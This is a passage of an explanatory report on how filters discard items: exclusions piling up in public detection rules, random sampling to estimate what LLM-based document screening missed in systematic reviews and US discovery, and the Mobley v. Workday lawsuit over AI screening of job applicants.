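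In 503 of the 1,642 cases (31%), the maintainer only added a value to an existing list. The number and arrangement of the rule's conditions stay the same, so a company that audits its rules by comparing their structure or looking for new conditions would not detect that the rule had been narrowed.

Dhananjeyan checked the test by labelling 120 revisions by hand, without the maintainers' commit messages. In 27 cases the text of the rule was not enough to decide. Of the 58 decided cases that the test had flagged, 48 actually narrowed the rule, a precision of 0.828 (95% interval 0.711 to 0.904). At that rate, about 1,359 of the 1,642 additions actually narrow a rule.

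The recall of 0.911 is much less secure. Among the unflagged revisions, 35 received a verdict, and four of those were narrowing that the test had missed. Scaled up to the groups they came from, these four imply about 133 missed cases:

1,359 / (1,359 + 133) = 0.911

But only 13 decided cases represent the largest group, the 5,861 revisions with no apparent change to the exclusions. None of the 13 was a miss. If one had been, the estimate would have included another 451 missed cases and recall would have fallen to about 0.70. Dhananjeyan was also the only labeller, and discussed 15 of the cases with an AI assistant.

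The preprint treats its ratio of 5.4 as a minimum because the test's known errors all make the accumulation look smaller. For instance, a maintainer who replaces two named programs with a whole directory widens the exclusion, but the test records a withdrawal because the number of values falls. The scheduled-task rule suggests that errors can also go the other way. Limiting its exclusion to Defender meant adding conditions, which the definition above counts as narrowing the rule, even though the rule now raises more alerts. The ratio is better read as an estimate with errors in both directions, although they would have to be very large to reverse the finding.

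### How long exclusions last

An earlier study, *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026), examined the same SigmaHQ revisions together with rules published by the security company Splunk. Some rules changed and then returned to their earlier structure at the next revision. In SigmaHQ, the median time to return was 114.5 hours, or just under five days. This median covers only changes that someone reversed, which happened at least once in 9.2% of the revised SigmaHQ rules. It omits an exclusion that has stood for five years, so it does not show that maintainers generally correct their mistakes quickly.

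*The Exclusion Ratchet* instead follows every exclusion from the day a maintainer added it, using the Kaplan–Meier method that medical researchers use to estimate survival. For each point in time, the method takes the exclusions still in place and under observation and calculates the share that maintainers removed. An exclusion added in 2025 is included for the months the data cover and then drops out, without counting as removed. By this estimate, 96.6% of exclusions last at least a month, 89.9% at least a year and 86.7% at least three years.

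Some of the recorded removals were only changes in spelling. One rule watches for programs that manipulate Windows' backup copies, as both backup software and ransomware do. It had had 27 exclusions added to it, of which 24 were still in force. The other three were recorded as removed only because a maintainer had spelled them differently.

When maintainers did remove an exclusion, they usually did so early, within six months in 52% of cases and within a year in 76%. The researchers suggest that this is because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt its review. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Many exclusions may also last because they are still right. For example, a backup program that caused false alarms in 2021 may well still be running. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from rule text which exclusions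 are mistakes.

The rules as a whole are not necessarily catching less. Long and Evans used a language model, GPT-5, to label the purpose of each SigmaHQ revision. It labelled 41.3% of revisions as expanding coverage and 30.2% as reducing false alarms, and 29.8% of the rules alternated between the two. These labels are a model's inferences, though the researchers checked them against their structural analysis. If they are roughly right, the preprint's conclusion that detection rules "narrow over time" is too broad, because maintainers also extend the rules to new threats as exclusions accumulate. The preprint's criticism of structural comparison also applies to only part of the earlier study, because GPT-5 did identify values added to a list as additions.

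### Whether the important exclusions get more attention

An exclusion matters more when no other rule would catch the same attack. SigmaHQ's contributors tag their rules with entries from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The tags cover 329 techniques, and 84 of those have only one rule. If maintainers reviewed exclusions by their consequences, the exclusions on these rules should be the first they remove.

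*The Exclusion Ratchet* found no sign of this. Maintainers had removed 8 of 71 exclusions (11%) on rules that were the only coverage for a technique, and 175 of 1,268 (14%) on rules whose technique other rules also covered. A comparison of the two survival curves gave p = 0.49, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

The preprint concludes that persistence is independent of coverage, but eight removals are too few to establish that. At the other group's rate there would have been about ten, and a moderate difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The tags are also unreliable, because contributors choose them and nobody checks them systematically. For example, one rule about failed attempts to open a Windows service database carries the tag for an unrelated technique. The researchers also judged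 coverage as it stood in 2026, whereas a maintainer deciding in 2021 may have faced a different set of rules. It is safer to conclude that there is no evidence that maintainers prioritize the exclusions with the most at stake.

### From public rules to a company's own

We cannot tell from SigmaHQ whether exclusions accumulate faster or slower inside a typical company, because a company may write its own rules, add exclusions or delete the ones it inherits. Companies seldom publish any of this because it would reveal what their systems miss. Since August 2024 contributors have also been able to put exclusions in separate files that apply to many rules at once, and the study may not include those.

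Companies that use the public collection inherit its exclusions, including some for software they have never run. In October 2022 the rule about backup copies gained a broad exclusion, with a comment that users should replace it with exclusions for the exact applications they run. The broad exclusion has remained unchanged in the public version for three and a half years, so a company that installs the rule without reading the comment gets it too.

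Some exclusions also depend on attributes that an attacker can influence. The researchers report that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that refer to file locations, though they did not observe any attacker doing so.

### Owners, reasons and expiry dates

In a public repository it is easy to see who added an exclusion and when. The excluded events can usually be recovered until the organisation deletes its logs. Metro Bank's software could not replay the transactions it had rejected, but a security team can run an old rule without its exclusion over stored logs and see what it missed. Anyone with permission to edit the rule can then remove the exclusion. Exclusions accumulate because people add them urgently to reduce noise and no one is responsible for removing them later.

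The evidence therefore supports giving each exclusion a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date. The reason should be specific enough, like Roth's comment about Defender, for a later reader to check whether it still holds. Each owner also needs a successor, since people change jobs.

Security products already offer some of this:

- Elastic's *Add and manage exceptions* describes fields for a comment and an expiry date, both optional.
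- In Google's security product, exclusions stay active until someone disables them by hand, according to Google's *Configure alert suppression*. Before creating one, an analyst can test how many detections it would have removed over the past 30 days. This is a useful check, but it may miss an event that happens twice a year.
- In Sentinel, Microsoft sets exceptions made through an automation rule to expire after 24 hours unless the analyst chooses a longer period, partly to reduce the risk of missing a real attack.

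Sentinel's automation rules have the further advantage that excluded incidents can still be checked, because the system creates each incident and then closes it automatically with a recorded reason. An analyst can instead edit the detection rule itself, which Microsoft describes as the way to make more detailed and permanent exceptions. Sentinel can also suggest exclusions. In documentation from 2024, Microsoft describes machine-learning models that identify items closely associated with incidents that analysts had closed as false alarms. The models may speed up the work, but exclusions will also accumulate faster unless someone removes old ones at the same pace.

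If the harmless software is still running when an exclusion expires, the false alarms return, and a busy analyst may renew the exclusion without looking at it. Reviewing the most consequential exclusions first would reduce that burden. *The Exclusion Ratchet* proposes starting with those that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy, which make up 657 of the 5,336 file-location values in the data. Another 984 are narrow and hard to satisfy, and can be left alone. The researchers also suggest warning maintainers before they approve an exclusion to a rule that is the only one covering a technique.

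Neither the preprint nor the three companies' documentation reports testing whether any of these controls reduces missed attacks. A security team could run such a test by putting expiry dates on the exclusions in a random half of its rules. The team would then stage harmless imitation attacks and compare how many each half caught and how many extra false alarms analysts had to read.

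## Document review: sampling what the software discarded

A security team can run an old rule over stored logs and count the alerts that an exclusion suppressed. Documents are harder to check because a person has to read each one to decide whether it mattered, and there may be millions. Lawyers and researchers therefore read a random sample of what their software discarded and use it to estimate how many of the rest mattered.

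### How most documents go unread

During discovery, a stage of an American lawsuit, each side must give the other the documents relevant to the dispute. The side that holds the documents normally decides which ones are relevant, or "responsive". It starts with the files of selected employees, called custodians. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a case in the federal court for Northern California, LinkedIn had 19 custodians, and the files of two of them came to about 800 gigabytes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

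Lawyers can filter a collection of this size in several ways. Search strings are fixed rules that exclude any document matching none of the chosen combinations of words. Technology-assisted review (TAR) usually means a machine-learning classifier that learns from documents lawyers have already marked and then scores the rest. Newer tools use a language model, which follows written instructions about the case and can work without marked examples.

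LinkedIn first applied 25 search strings, then sent only the matching documents to Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool that made the final decision on each (DLA Piper, 2026). The tool returns a recommendation, citations to the text and a rationale for every document it reviews, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*.

Researchers face the same problem when they write a systematic review, which is meant to cover every study on a question. They search databases with broad keywords and then screen the titles and abstracts. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, had 15,808 records to screen for a review of software that tries to detect lies in text. They used ASReview, a free program that re-ranks the unread records each time a person labels one, putting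 those most likely to be relevant first. The two screeners used one model until they had met several conditions, including 50 irrelevant records in a row, and then a different model until they had seen 100 in a row. By the end they had read 2,226 titles and abstracts, and no one had seen the other 13,582 records (86%).

### The estimate step by step

Lawyers call a discard sample an elusion test, and their "elusion rate" is the false omission rate. The calculation is short:

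1. Count the discarded items, N.
2. Draw n of them at random, so that every discarded item has the same chance of selection.
3. Have people judge each one without seeing the software's verdict, and count the relevant ones, x.
4. Scale up: missed ≈ N × x/n.
5. Compare with what the filter let through: recall ≈ found / (found + missed).

"Found" has to mean relevant items that people confirmed, not everything that the filter passed.

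Li, Sha and Chen published an audit of this kind in *TensorBound* (October 2026). They were collecting reports of one type of bug in the software that prepares AI models to run on chips. A language model reviewed 7,509 public records twice, with a third review to settle disagreements. It passed 780 records to people and excluded the other 6,729.

The sampling design supports the calculation. The researchers fixed their criteria before drawing the sample, then made three random draws of 200 exclusions each without replacement, which together form a simple random sample of 600. Two people judged every record independently, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. They found four relevant reports. Among the 780 records that the model had passed, people eventually confirmed 264. So:

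missed ≈ 6,729 × 4/600 ≈ 45

recall ≈ 264 / (264 + 45) ≈ 85%

Had the researchers counted all 780 passed records as found, recall would have come out at 95%.

Of the 600 sampled exclusions, 596 (99.33%) were correct, but almost any filter would score highly on this measure because so few records in the collection are relevant.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Each relevant report in the sample stands for about eleven in the whole discard pile, so one more or one fewer makes a noticeable difference. The three draws show this, because each could have been an audit in its own right:

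| Draw | Relevant reports | Estimated missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Second 200 | 3 | 101 | 72% |
| Third 200 | 1 | 34 | 89% |
| All 600 | 4 | 45 | 85% |

A team that could afford only 200 records might have announced perfect recall or 72%, depending on its luck.

For the full sample, *TensorBound* gives a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 111 missed reports. If there had been fewer than 14, the chance of finding four or more in a sample of 600 would have been below 2.5%, as would the chance of finding four or fewer if there had been more than 111. The interval for recall therefore runs from 70% to 95%, which means the filter lost an estimated 5% to 30% of the relevant reports. Halving the width of the interval would take very roughly four times as many records, or over a third of the pile.

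The researchers had also set a test in advance, which was to show that at least 95% of the exclusions were correct. The filter would have passed with up to 21 relevant reports in the sample. But 21 would have implied that it had missed about 236 reports, nearly half of the relevant ones, for a recall of 53%. Anyone who sets a standard for discards should first work out what recall it would allow.

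The estimate also covers only the records that entered the collection, because a sample of the discards cannot include records that an earlier filter removed. For PyTorch, one of the projects studied, the researchers gathered only reports tagged as silent wrong results, so crash reports without that tag were never among the 7,509.

### What a sample with no misses proves

Suppose that a random sample of n discards contains nothing relevant. If the true share of relevant items in the pile is p, the chance of such a clean sample is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

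(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A clean sample of 100 is compatible with a false omission rate of up to 3%, and a clean sample of 1,000 with up to 0.3%.

Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, reviewed research on the heat that buildings, traffic and people release in cities. A language model screened 3,035 records for them and rated its confidence in each decision. It rejected 2,343 records twice with high or medium confidence. The researchers then checked a random sample from each confidence group and found no wrongly rejected records.

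None of the 90 sampled high-confidence rejections was relevant. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.3% on the share of all high-confidence rejections that were relevant. The researchers used a slightly more cautious formula and reported about 4%. They then accepted all the high-confidence rejections without further review.

The researchers sampled the medium-confidence group more heavily, which implies that the high-confidence group had more than 1,400 records. If the filter wrongly discarded 3.3% of those, it lost at least 46 relevant papers, compared with 577 in the final collection. This is the worst case the sample allows, and the true number may be zero. The review did not aim to be complete, but a medical review that needed every trial of a drug would have more reason to continue.

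The medium-confidence group shows that a small sample with no relevant records proves little. None of the 60 sampled rejections was relevant here either. But nine had looked plausible enough to require reading the full paper, so the researchers reviewed the rest of the group and found 12 relevant papers. In a group of 900 records with 12 relevant ones, a random sample of 60 would miss all 12 about 43% of the time.

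### Other recent audits

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reports a figure that needs correcting before it is compared with the others. The paper reviews research on using language models to judge whether software behaves correctly. A model excluded 2,067 of 2,245 records. Two people who could not see the model's labels then screened all 178 records it had kept and a random 10% of its exclusions (207), spread across the reasons for exclusion.

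The human reviewers retained 114 of the 178 records the model kept and one of the 207 sampled from its discards. The review reports the model's recall as 114 in 115, or 99.1%, but this counts all the records the model kept and only a tenth of those it discarded. The one miss therefore represents about ten, and the better estimate is 114 in 124, or 92%. Mughal and Bilal separately project about nine further misses among the exclusions nobody checked, with an interval from roughly 0 to 50. With 50 further misses, recall would be about 69%.

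Loconte and colleagues checked exclusions made by people rather than by software. The two screeners had marked 1,831 records as irrelevant and worried that fatigue had led to mistakes. They had the program rank these records by likely relevance, then reread them from the top until they reached 50 in a row that they still considered irrelevant. They reread 220 and returned 20 to the review.

The screeners chose the 220 records because they were the likeliest mistakes, so the 9% error rate in that group (20 of 220) can't be scaled up to 166 wrongly excluded records among the 1,831. The check found at least 20 errors, but it can't be used to estimate the total. It was a good way to recover records, probably better than a random sample of the same size.

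| Subject of the review | Discards checked | How the researchers chose them | Relevant | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compiler bugs | 600 of 6,729 | At random | 4 | About 45 missed (14 to 111) |
| Software testing | 207 of 2,067 | At random, by reason for exclusion | 1 | About 10 missed |
| Urban heat, high confidence | 90 | At random | 0 | Miss rate of up to 3–4% |
| Urban heat, medium confidence | 60, then the rest | At random, then all | 0, then 12 | 12 recovered |
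| Lie detection | 220 of 1,831 | Likeliest mistakes first | 20 | 20 recovered, total unknown |

The lie-detection check was also limited to the 1,831 records that people had excluded. Nobody sampled the larger group of 13,582 records that the program had ranked too low to read. If a random sample of 300 from that group had contained no relevant records, it would have suggested that the program had missed at most about 1% of the group, or 136 records.

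Some indirect evidence about that pile comes from 158 records that the screeners labelled before the ranking began, a random 1% of the collection balanced by year, database and type of document. Eight were relevant, which suggested about 800 relevant records in total. The team called this estimate crude and used it only to decide how long to keep reading. If that estimate was right, the 415 relevant records they eventually found were about half of the total. But the 95% interval for 8 in 158 corresponds to anything from about 350 to 1,500 records, so the sample is compatible with the review having missed almost none of the relevant records or most of them. The researchers later excluded 208 of the 497 reports they assessed in full (42%), so the loss to the finished review would be smaller than the number of relevant records missed.

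### Rare items and doubtful labels

When relevant documents are rarer, reviewers must read more of the discards to show that the filter caught most of them. Suppose a company discards a million documents, finds 10,000 relevant ones among those it kept, and wants to show that recall was at least 90%. It must rule out more than about 1,100 misses, and by the rule of three, a random sample of 2,700 discards with no relevant documents in it is enough. If the company had found only 100 relevant documents, it would have to rule out more than 11 misses, which would take a sample of more than 200,000. Reading that many would use up much of the time the filter saved.

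Researchers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where they expect mistakes, as the urban heat review did with the medium-confidence group. They must then scale up the results from each group separately. They can also look for missing items without relying on the filter. The urban heat team followed the reference lists of its accepted papers and added 47 more. Most had been missed because older papers did not use the modern keywords.

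The estimate also assumes that people can recognize a relevant document, which they often cannot do consistently. In the urban heat review, two reviewers agreed on both the decision and the topic for 180 of 262 uncertain records (69%). In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) used screening decisions on research about causes of death, each made by one expert. An expert rechecked the 1,346 articles on which a language model disagreed with the original decision, and changed 114 of those decisions. Some of the changes may only have affected the stated reason for exclusion, and nobody rechecked the articles on which the model agreed with the original decision.

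Errors like these matter more in a discard pile than elsewhere because it contains so few relevant items to outweigh them. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant records as relevant, a sample of 600 will contain about six false hits, more than the four misses reported in the compiler audit. The audit's two reviewers disagreed on eight of the 600 records before agreeing on four misses. If discussion had turned two more of those eight into misses, the estimate would have risen to about 67 and recall would have fallen to 80%. The published confidence interval covers only sampling error, not the uncertainty in the reviewers' judgments.

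Independent double review helps, and so does publishing the decisions. Mughal and Bilal released the model's decisions and the sampled exclusions, so a reader who doubts a label can check the record. The compiler study's release includes scripts that check its arithmetic, but it omits the list of sampled records and the individual judgments.

### When one document matters more than the rest

Recall counts every document equally, but a lawsuit can depend on one document. A company might hand over 95% of the relevant documents and still leave out a memo in which an engineer warned of a defect. If that memo is one of a million discarded documents, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including it.

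This objection is correct, but it applies equally to lawyers reading by hand, who also miss documents. The objection shows that an acceptable recall figure should not end the search. Another check is to test the filter on items already known to be important. Before searching, Loconte and colleagues listed key reports from two earlier reviews, and the screeners could not stop until they had marked all of those reports as relevant. A company can do the same with documents that a witness has mentioned. The test shows whether the filter catches important documents of a kind somebody anticipated, but the filter may still miss a memo that uses a code name for the defect.

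The opposing party in a lawsuit can also look for gaps, and is often the most likely to notice that a single document is missing. For example, if LinkedIn produced an email replying to a message it had not produced, the plaintiffs could ask for that specific message.

### What US courts require

The plaintiffs in *Schulte* asked for the elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking aiR's predictions. They also asked the court to stop LinkedIn from using search strings before the AI review, and to make it run aiR on the complete files of all 19 custodians. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all these requests in an order she signed on 30 June 2026, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

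The plaintiffs had argued only that filtering with search strings before the AI review was improper. They had not shown that these particular strings were too narrow, and Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that they needed to. The judge also considered processing everything disproportionate, given the cost of hosting and reviewing so much data.

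She refused the figures for two independent reasons. First, LinkedIn had already told the plaintiffs more than the case's order on electronic documents required. It had said that aiR made the final decisions, that it had used no training documents, and that people checked samples from each category of result. Second, the judge applied a general principle against "discovery on discovery", or demands to investigate how the other side searched. A party that wants such information must first point to a specific deficiency, and Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* adds that speculation is not enough.

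This puts the plaintiffs in a similar position to Metro Bank's staff, whose committee dropped a review because nobody had yet substantiated the problem. An elusion estimate is the most direct evidence that a filter is losing relevant documents, but the plaintiffs could not get one without other evidence that the filter was deficient. The judge's position is still defensible, because if every party could demand a full account of the other's search, arguing about the search could cost more than the rest of the case. Plaintiffs can also look for deficiencies in other ways, such as questioning witnesses or comparing what they receive with documents they already hold. These methods will reveal a conspicuous gap more readily than a general loss of three documents in ten.

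Even an elusion estimate for aiR would not have addressed the plaintiffs' other worry, that the search strings had already removed relevant documents. The sample would have come only from the documents that aiR rejected. To measure what the strings missed, someone would have to sample the documents that matched no string.

New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) reports that the court applied the same standard to generative AI as to older forms of TAR, reasonableness and proportionality. The article attributes LinkedIn's success to the process around the tool, including sampling and validation. The plaintiffs had not challenged the use of aiR itself, so the order does not settle how a court would respond to such a challenge.

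A week later, the same federal court entered a very different order in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. On 7 July 2026, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman approved rules for AI review that the two sides had agreed on in advance. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the rules require logs of how the instructions to the AI changed, a sample of the discards (the "null set") at 95% confidence, and an elusion rate of no more than 3%. Kelly Twigger, who presents a podcast on discovery cases, calls this the first agreed protocol she has seen that treats generative AI review as its own category, but says she would never have agreed to it herself.

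The 3% cap does not by itself secure good recall. Suppose a company finds 10,000 relevant documents and discards 500,000 documents. An elusion rate of 3% would mean 15,000 missed documents and a recall of 40%. If the company discards only 20,000, the same rate means 600 missed documents and a recall of 94%. A party negotiating such a protocol should therefore also ask for a minimum recall, or at least for the counts needed to calculate recall.

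Other courts have allowed more scrutiny than the court in *Schulte*. In June 2025, in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the court let Uber check how the plaintiffs' lawyers had sorted their clients' social media posts. Uber could review samples, learn which items the lawyers had marked as responsive and negotiate over the ones it disputed, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*. This addresses part of the labelling problem, because the side that benefits from a narrow reading of "relevant" no longer decides alone which items qualify.

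Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* describes an earlier case in which a company had to produce a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had tagged as non-responsive. The sample shows how people trained the classifier rather than what it later discarded, but the classifier is likely to repeat any systematic mistakes in their tagging. The firm considers the courts split on disclosure and expects results to vary where no protocol governs the question. There is little authority on access to the AI's instructions. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal court in Connecticut ordered a party to produce its AI search prompts, but Favro's *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts* points out that the order applied only in the limited context of expert evidence.

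Drawing on *Schulte*, commentators advise parties to agree in the protocol, before discovery begins, to disclose error and elusion figures. At that stage each side can still ask for something in return, and neither knows what the figures will be.

### Returning documents before trial

Excluded items are easier to restore in discovery than they were at Metro Bank, whose software could not reload rejected transactions. The parties must preserve relevant evidence, and a document that a search string excluded remains in the custodian's files, where the company can run a wider search or a new set of instructions over it. The opponent has a strong interest in finding what is missing, and a judge with no stake in the filter can order further review. There may also be months or years to restore a document before the trial, when its exclusion would take effect.

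The judge in *Schulte* denied the motions but left this route open. The judge told the parties to confer about the search strings, and the plaintiffs may return to court if they believe the strings need adjusting and cannot reach agreement, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026). If they succeed, documents that the strings removed will go to aiR.

A discard sample is most useful during the review, when the company can still correct the search strings or instructions and run them again. Lawyers question witnesses and commission expert reports before trial, and they may have to repeat that work if a missed document turns up afterwards. Many cases also settle, and a party that settles without having seen the engineer's memo has little chance of reopening the agreement.

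Systematic reviews have no opposing party or judge to check what the software discarded, so researchers have to audit the exclusions themselves. Recent audits show that some do, and that they can put records back before drawing their conclusions. They put back 20 in the lie-detection review, and in the urban heat review they put back 37 by rerunning the model and then auditing its rejections. If a reader later discovers a missing study, the researchers can add it to an updated edition, but other people may already have relied on the first one.

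## Job applicants rejected before a recruiter looks

Hiring leaves much less time than a lawsuit to restore what a filter removed, and applicants usually do not know that software has filtered them out.

Workday sells a widely used system for handling job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case, the company told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform since September 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). A Reuters story in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* describes the case as the first broad challenge to the algorithms behind AI screening software. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, but the orders so far explain how such a filter works and why claims about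 it are so hard to prove.

### From the upload to the rejection email

On Workday's platform, an applicant typically follows a link from a job site to the employer's own page, creates an account, and uploads a résumé or types in the details. Some employers also require an assessment or a personality test. What happens next varies, but screening systems commonly have five steps:

1. Parsing: software splits the résumé into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. If it misreads a two-column layout, a real qualification may disappear at this point.
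2. Knock-out questions: the employer sets fixed conditions, such as holding a nursing licence, and a wrong answer ends the application.
3. Scoring: a model, often a machine-learning one, estimates how well each remaining applicant fits the job.
4. Ranking: the system lists the applicants by score, or lets the recruiter display only the top group.
5. Rejection: the system sends the emails by itself, or a recruiter sends hundreds at once.

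Workday's Candidate Skills Match uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also return "pending" or "unable to score", a missing prediction that Tucker calls algorithmic exclusion. An employer that opens only the strong and good applications will not see applicants without a score, even though the software has not rated them a poor match.

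Employers can switch the feature on or off. Since buying HiredScore in 2024, Workday has also offered Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a job, and Fetch, which searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest for new openings.

### A human decision about unread applications

A Workday spokesperson told ITPro that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers keep full control of their hiring (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). Both claims can be true even when nobody has looked at most of the applications.

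Suppose an employer receives 600 applications for one job. A knock-out question removes 150. The software grades the other 450 and rates 45 as strong. The recruiter reads those 45 and telephones nine people, and a manager meets three and hires one. The recruiter then selects everyone else on the list and clicks "reject". People make every decision except the 150 knock-outs, yet nobody opens 555 of the 600 applications (92.5%).

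Suppose half of the 450 applicants are over forty and just as suitable as the younger half, but received only 15 of the 45 strong grades. A recruiter who treats those 45 applicants fairly will still call about twice as many younger people as older ones. She has no reason to suspect a problem, because she doesn't see the ages of the people whose applications she never opened.

The outcome also depends on how the recruiter uses the grades. If she ignores them and reads applications in the order they arrive, the same software filters out no one. An investigator would therefore need to know which applications she opened and what grades the software gave, which the settings alone would not show.

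Workday argued in court that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Judge Rita Lin pointed to Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match and to its website, which advertised AI-driven job recommendations. She wrote that even if the software cannot reject anyone by itself, an applicant graded "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation.

### What Derek Mobley alleges

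Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He is a Black man over forty with a finance degree and a history of anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening tools and has been rejected every time. One of those jobs, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly had the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He also says he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

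Workday asked the court to dismiss the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let most of it continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case, so the order does not establish any of them.

The surviving claims allege disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Mobley had to describe a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and give grounds for thinking it caused the disparity. Lin considered the number of rejections, the hours at which they arrived and Mobley's claims about biased training data together enough for a plausible inference. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged at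 most that Workday knew about the effects, which did not amount to intent under the case law she applied.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they sound. If Mobley had a 3% chance of getting past the first stage each time, and the chances were independent, the probability of 100 rejections would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a 1% chance each time, it would be 37%. The chances were probably not independent, because any weakness in his résumé would have counted against him with every employer. On a platform with so many applicants, some people will have very long runs of rejections whatever the software does.

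The email sent at 1:50 a.m. suggests that nobody at Unum read the application, although an employee in another time zone could have done so. Either a knock-out question or an AI score could have produced it, and neither would show that race, age or disability played a part. According to ITPro, another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says some employers told her she lacked a minimum requirement that she met. If so, a parsing error or a badly written knock-out question seems at least as likely a cause as a biased score.

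### When a software vendor counts as an employer

American laws against job discrimination apply to employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was none of these because it sold software.

Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because such an agency finds workers for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But she held that a company can be liable in its own right as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated these functions to it.

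At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them. Workday's lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know about the screening. It seemed to Lin that without agency liability nobody would then be liable, since the employers did not know and the law would not cover the vendor.

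Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. In an earlier case, a court had held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher retirement payments for men. She wrote that under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

Most software vendors remain outside the rule. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program has no role in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly does have a role, because it uses machine learning to recommend some candidates and reject others.

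Knowing whether a fixed condition or a model's score led to a rejection helps establish who is responsible. The employer is responsible for a fixed condition it wrote, and the vendor may share responsibility for a score from a model it trained. Responsibility can be harder to assign in real systems, for example when an employer adjusts the weights in a vendor's model. Applicants also can't tell which case applies, because the rejection email reads the same.

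### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants and invite them to join his age claim in a collective action, a joint lawsuit that people must opt in to. Courts approve collective actions in two steps. The first, preliminary certification, requires little more than a plausible claim that the members are in a similar situation. After the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to examine that claim more closely and break up the group.

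The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this phrase by three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

A person whom the employer's own fixed criteria removed is therefore outside the group, even if Workday's software applied them.

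Workday objected that employers use its features differently, and that the members had different qualifications and rejection histories. It pointed out that the plaintiffs had not met the minimum requirements for every job and had received some interviews. Lin replied that the members all shared the central question of whether the AI system disadvantages people over forty. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer without being the best candidate. Qualifications could still matter later, when the court decides who is owed money.

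The court approved a plan for notifying people in December 2025, according to Charap and Houri's (2023) case summary for a litigation database. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, invited anyone who had applied through the platform since September 2020, and was 40 or older at the time, to join by 7 March 2026. More than 15,000 people joined. The invitation could hardly have been narrower, because applicants do not know whether an AI feature graded them.

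Workday has also argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants as the plaintiffs claim. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reports, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software screens out people with health problems through indirect signs, such as patterns of medical leave, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

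### Who holds the evidence

Metro Bank held the evidence of its own exclusions, but the evidence about Workday's filter is spread among organisations that have little reason to share it.

In 2025 Lin expected that the parties could identify who had been graded. Workday hosts the applicants' data and can see which employers have enabled AI features. It confirmed that, with a customer's consent, it can look up the grade that Candidate Skills Match gave a particular person. Its contracts forbid it to open applicants' confidential data except under a court order. Graduation years and work history could often serve as a substitute for age.

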